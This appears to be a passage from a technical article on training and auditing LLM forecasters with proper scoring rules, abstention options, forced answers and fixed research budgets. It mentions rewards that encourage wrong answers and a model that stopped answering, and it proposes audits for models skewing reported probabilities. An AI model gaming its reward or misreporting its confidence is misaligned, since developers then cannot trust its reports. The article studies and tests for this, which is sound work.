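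Tan and colleagues found that doubling the Brier term barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it almost to zero on another. On the second set, one reward that passes their theoretical test also did badly, with 33% accuracy on easy questions compared with 53% for a reward based on correctness alone. The theory identifies rewards that encourage wrong answers, but it doesn't predict how well a particular training run will go.

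### Why event forecasts don't need the extra term

A yes/no forecasting question fixes the event, so the model chooses only the probability. A forecaster that believes the event has a 30% chance scores −0.21 on average if it reports 30% and −0.30 if it reports 0%. It cannot improve its score by replacing the event with one that is certain not to happen, so the reward needs no separate term for correctness.

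*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trains forecasters with a reward that depends only on the reported probability and the outcome. The researchers also set the reward for an unreadable output so that it could not exceed the reward for a forecast. It was −1 under the Brier reward, equal to the reward for the worst possible forecast, and −8 under the log reward, where the worst forecast received −6.9. At most 0.27% of the trained models' test forecasts were unreadable.

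Adding a bonus for being on the correct side of 50% would leave the honest report optimal, but it wouldn't help with small probabilities, because reports of 1% and 0.01% would receive the same bonus. If every report in a group is below 50%, subtracting the group's mean removes the bonus.

This difference helps explain why the log score can look harmful in one study and useful in another. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the model trained on the log score had the lowest calibration error of the five, and it could not pick an answer that was sure to be wrong. A model can do so on open-ended forecasting questions, such as who will become prime minister, so training on them requires the correctness term.

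### Thresholds applied outside the model

Applying a threshold after training works only if the probability is accurate on the questions where the developer uses it. Moon tested this with 12 versions of small open models. Each model answered every question. Moon then asked it in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "correct" as its confidence. Moon recalibrated this confidence against known answers and kept only the answers above a threshold. The table compares the results with those from the prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply.

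| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" prompt | Answered with the external threshold | Accuracy with the external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 89% |

Unlike the prompt, the external threshold controlled coverage as intended. It also scored clearly better at 50%. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90% both methods scored about the same as never answering.

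These results used recalibration data from the same collection of questions as the test. When Moon recalibrated on one trivia set, TriviaQA, and applied the 75% threshold to another, PopQA, the models answered 29% of questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. When the sets were swapped, the threshold was too strict but did no harm. A forecasting developer could run into the same problem by calibrating on last year's elections and applying the result to this year's disease outbreaks.

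Recalibration also needs enough resolved questions. For one model, the 75% threshold was worse than never answering when Moon recalibrated with 100 labelled questions, but better with 200. The model was often wrong on those questions. For probabilities near 1%, a developer would need far more questions, because 200 would contain only about two events.

### Does stated confidence track correctness?

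A model's stated confidence may reflect how likely the model is to stand by its answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on eight models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model's input did not mention this second step until after it had stated its confidence.

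Kumaran measured how often a model's stated confidence was higher for an answer it later gave to the user than for one it withheld, and how often it was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, the first figure was on average 16 percentage points higher than the second. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answer tokens showed no such gap on average after calibration.

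Stated confidence would predict a model's choices better than its correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, while correctness still depends partly on luck. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from the token probabilities. In four models without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice 64% of the time (chance is 50%), but correctness only 49%.

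In one model, Gemma 4, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state just after it answered could predict whether the model would later withhold that answer. It predicted this much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct (0.94 against 0.66, where 0.5 is chance), even though the model had not yet seen the option to withhold.

Kumaran tested general-purpose models on questions with known answers, and confidence in an answer differs from the probability of an event. RLCR shows that training can bring stated confidence closer to correctness. But if the same internal state affects both the number a model states and its willingness to answer, rewarding the model for not answering could also change the number. Developers can check for this, as described below.

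### Random forced answers

If requiring an answer to every question is too expensive, or if users need a model that can decline, a developer can require answers to a random tenth of the skipped questions and count each of those answers ten times.

In the 1,000-question example, the forecaster answers 100 questions with an average belief of 5.5% and skips 900 with a belief of 0.5%. The developer forces answers on 90 of the 900. The weighted average is

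(100 × 5.5% + 10 × 90 × 0.5%) / 1,000 = 1.0%,

which is the true average, whereas the voluntary answers alone give 5.5%. If beliefs on the skipped questions differ, the estimate is right on average but varies with the draw. For example, if 810 of those beliefs are 0.1% and 90 are 4.1%, the estimate typically misses 1.0% by about 0.1 percentage points.

Scores vary much more because they depend on whether rare events happen. The table again assumes that every skipped question has a 0.5% chance. The expected Brier score over all 1,000 questions is 0.0097.

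| Share of skipped questions forced | Forced answers | Chance that none of their events happens | Standard deviation of the estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 900 | 1% | 0.0029 |
| 50% | 450 | 10% | 0.0036 |
| 10% | 90 | 64% | 0.0069 |
| 1% | 9 | 96% | 0.0211 |

If the developer forces an answer a tenth of the time, the forced answers usually include no event, and the forecaster looks better than it is. If they include one event, it counts ten times and adds about 0.01 to the estimated score, roughly doubling it. The developer would need nearly six times as many questions to match the precision of answering everything.

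The same weighting works in training. The developer multiplies the whole reward for a forced answer by ten. The honest report remains best because the draw doesn't depend on the outcome. But the worst Brier reward falls from −1 to −10, which makes training less stable. Forcing a larger share of answers allows smaller weights, which reduces this problem.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats abstentions as missing data and explains why the draw has to be random. We can estimate how a classifier would have done on the questions it skipped only if every question had some chance of being answered, a condition statisticians call positivity. If a model always skips a certain kind of question, we have no evidence of how it would do on that kind, and no weighting can make up for that.

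A forced answer also depends on how much research the model has done. If the model skips a question before searching, its forced answer gives its probability without the search. A developer who wants its probability after a full search has to run that search first. Weighting of this kind is an established statistical method, but its use in training event forecasters is still a proposal.

### Fixed research budgets

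A score penalty for each search discourages research on rare events first, even when every report is honest. Developers can instead set a budget for each question in advance, such as ten searches and 8,000 tokens, and deduct nothing from the score for searches within it. In the bankruptcy example, research that improved the expected Brier score by 0.0017 would then still be worthwhile, whereas a penalty of 0.005 would have prevented it.

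A single budget shared by all questions would bring the problem back. Suppose a forecaster has 500 searches to divide among 500 uncertain questions and 500 questions about bankruptcies. If a search improves the score by 0.0324 on an uncertain question and by 0.0017 on a bankruptcy question, the forecaster gets the best total score by using every search on the uncertain questions. The developer therefore has to assign a budget to each question, and can give larger budgets to questions about rare events with serious consequences.

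A model with a budget may waste searches on easy questions or stop long before the limit. All the models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* could write up to 16,384 tokens, but on average each used less than a sixth of that. Developers therefore need to record what a model uses as well as what it is allowed. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running the agents.

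The RLCR experiment gives some indirect support for not penalizing length. Its answers had a limit of 1,536 tokens but no penalty below it, and they grew longer during training as the analysis of uncertainty improved. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its answers shrank from 249 tokens to 113 and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A per-token penalty might have taught the model to drop the analysis. No study seems to have compared the small probabilities reported by event forecasters trained with a fixed token limit and those trained with an equivalent per-token penalty, so the advantage of a limit remains a prediction.

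### Audits of the reported probabilities

Developers can check whether the option to abstain changes the probabilities a model reports. The table separates what researchers have tested from what is only proposed.

| Audit | Result if reports are honest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reward for silence and compare reports on the same questions | Coverage changes but the probabilities don't | Proposal for event forecasts; Moon varied a stated threshold and compared decisions to answer |
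| Raise the threshold and look for skipped questions that the model now answers | There are none | Moon tested this on factual questions and found many reversals in one model |
| Compare forced and voluntary reports on the same questions | The probabilities match | Proposal for event forecasts; Moon compared forced and voluntary answers to factual questions |

For the first audit, a developer could train versions of a forecaster with silence rewards of −0.25, −0.16 and −0.0475. Coverage should fall from one version to the next as the forecaster declines more of the questions it is uncertain about. But an honest forecaster would answer questions about 1% risks in all three versions, so the developer can compare its small probabilities directly. Each version should receive the same stored evidence, so that differences in search results can't explain differences in the reported probabilities.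 Several training runs at each reward would show how much the reports vary by chance.

Stating the reward for silence in a single model's prompt would take fewer resources. Moon found that models sometimes changed their answers when the prompt changed, which altered the results of some comparisons. A developer should therefore repeat the same prompt several times to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

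The comparison should use odds, because a change from 1% to 0.1% is a tenfold reduction in risk but less than one percentage point. If repeated reports on a question typically differ from their average by a factor of two, a developer could detect a general shift of about 20% in the odds with 100 questions. Checking probabilities this small against outcomes would take hundreds or thousands of questions, but this audit doesn't need any outcomes. The developer should count reports of exactly 0% separately, because their odds are zero and a ratio is meaningless.

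To compare forced and voluntary reports, the developer asks the model each question twice, once with the option to decline and once without it. Comparing the probabilities on questions the model answers both times shows whether the option changes them. For the questions it declines, the developer has only the forced reports and has to check them against outcomes.

A model could pass all three audits by reporting 0% for every rare event, regardless of the reward for not answering. The audits can therefore only supplement a proper score on resolved questions. They can still reveal problems that don't show up in voluntary answers, as forced answers did for the model that stopped answering in Che and colleagues' experiment.
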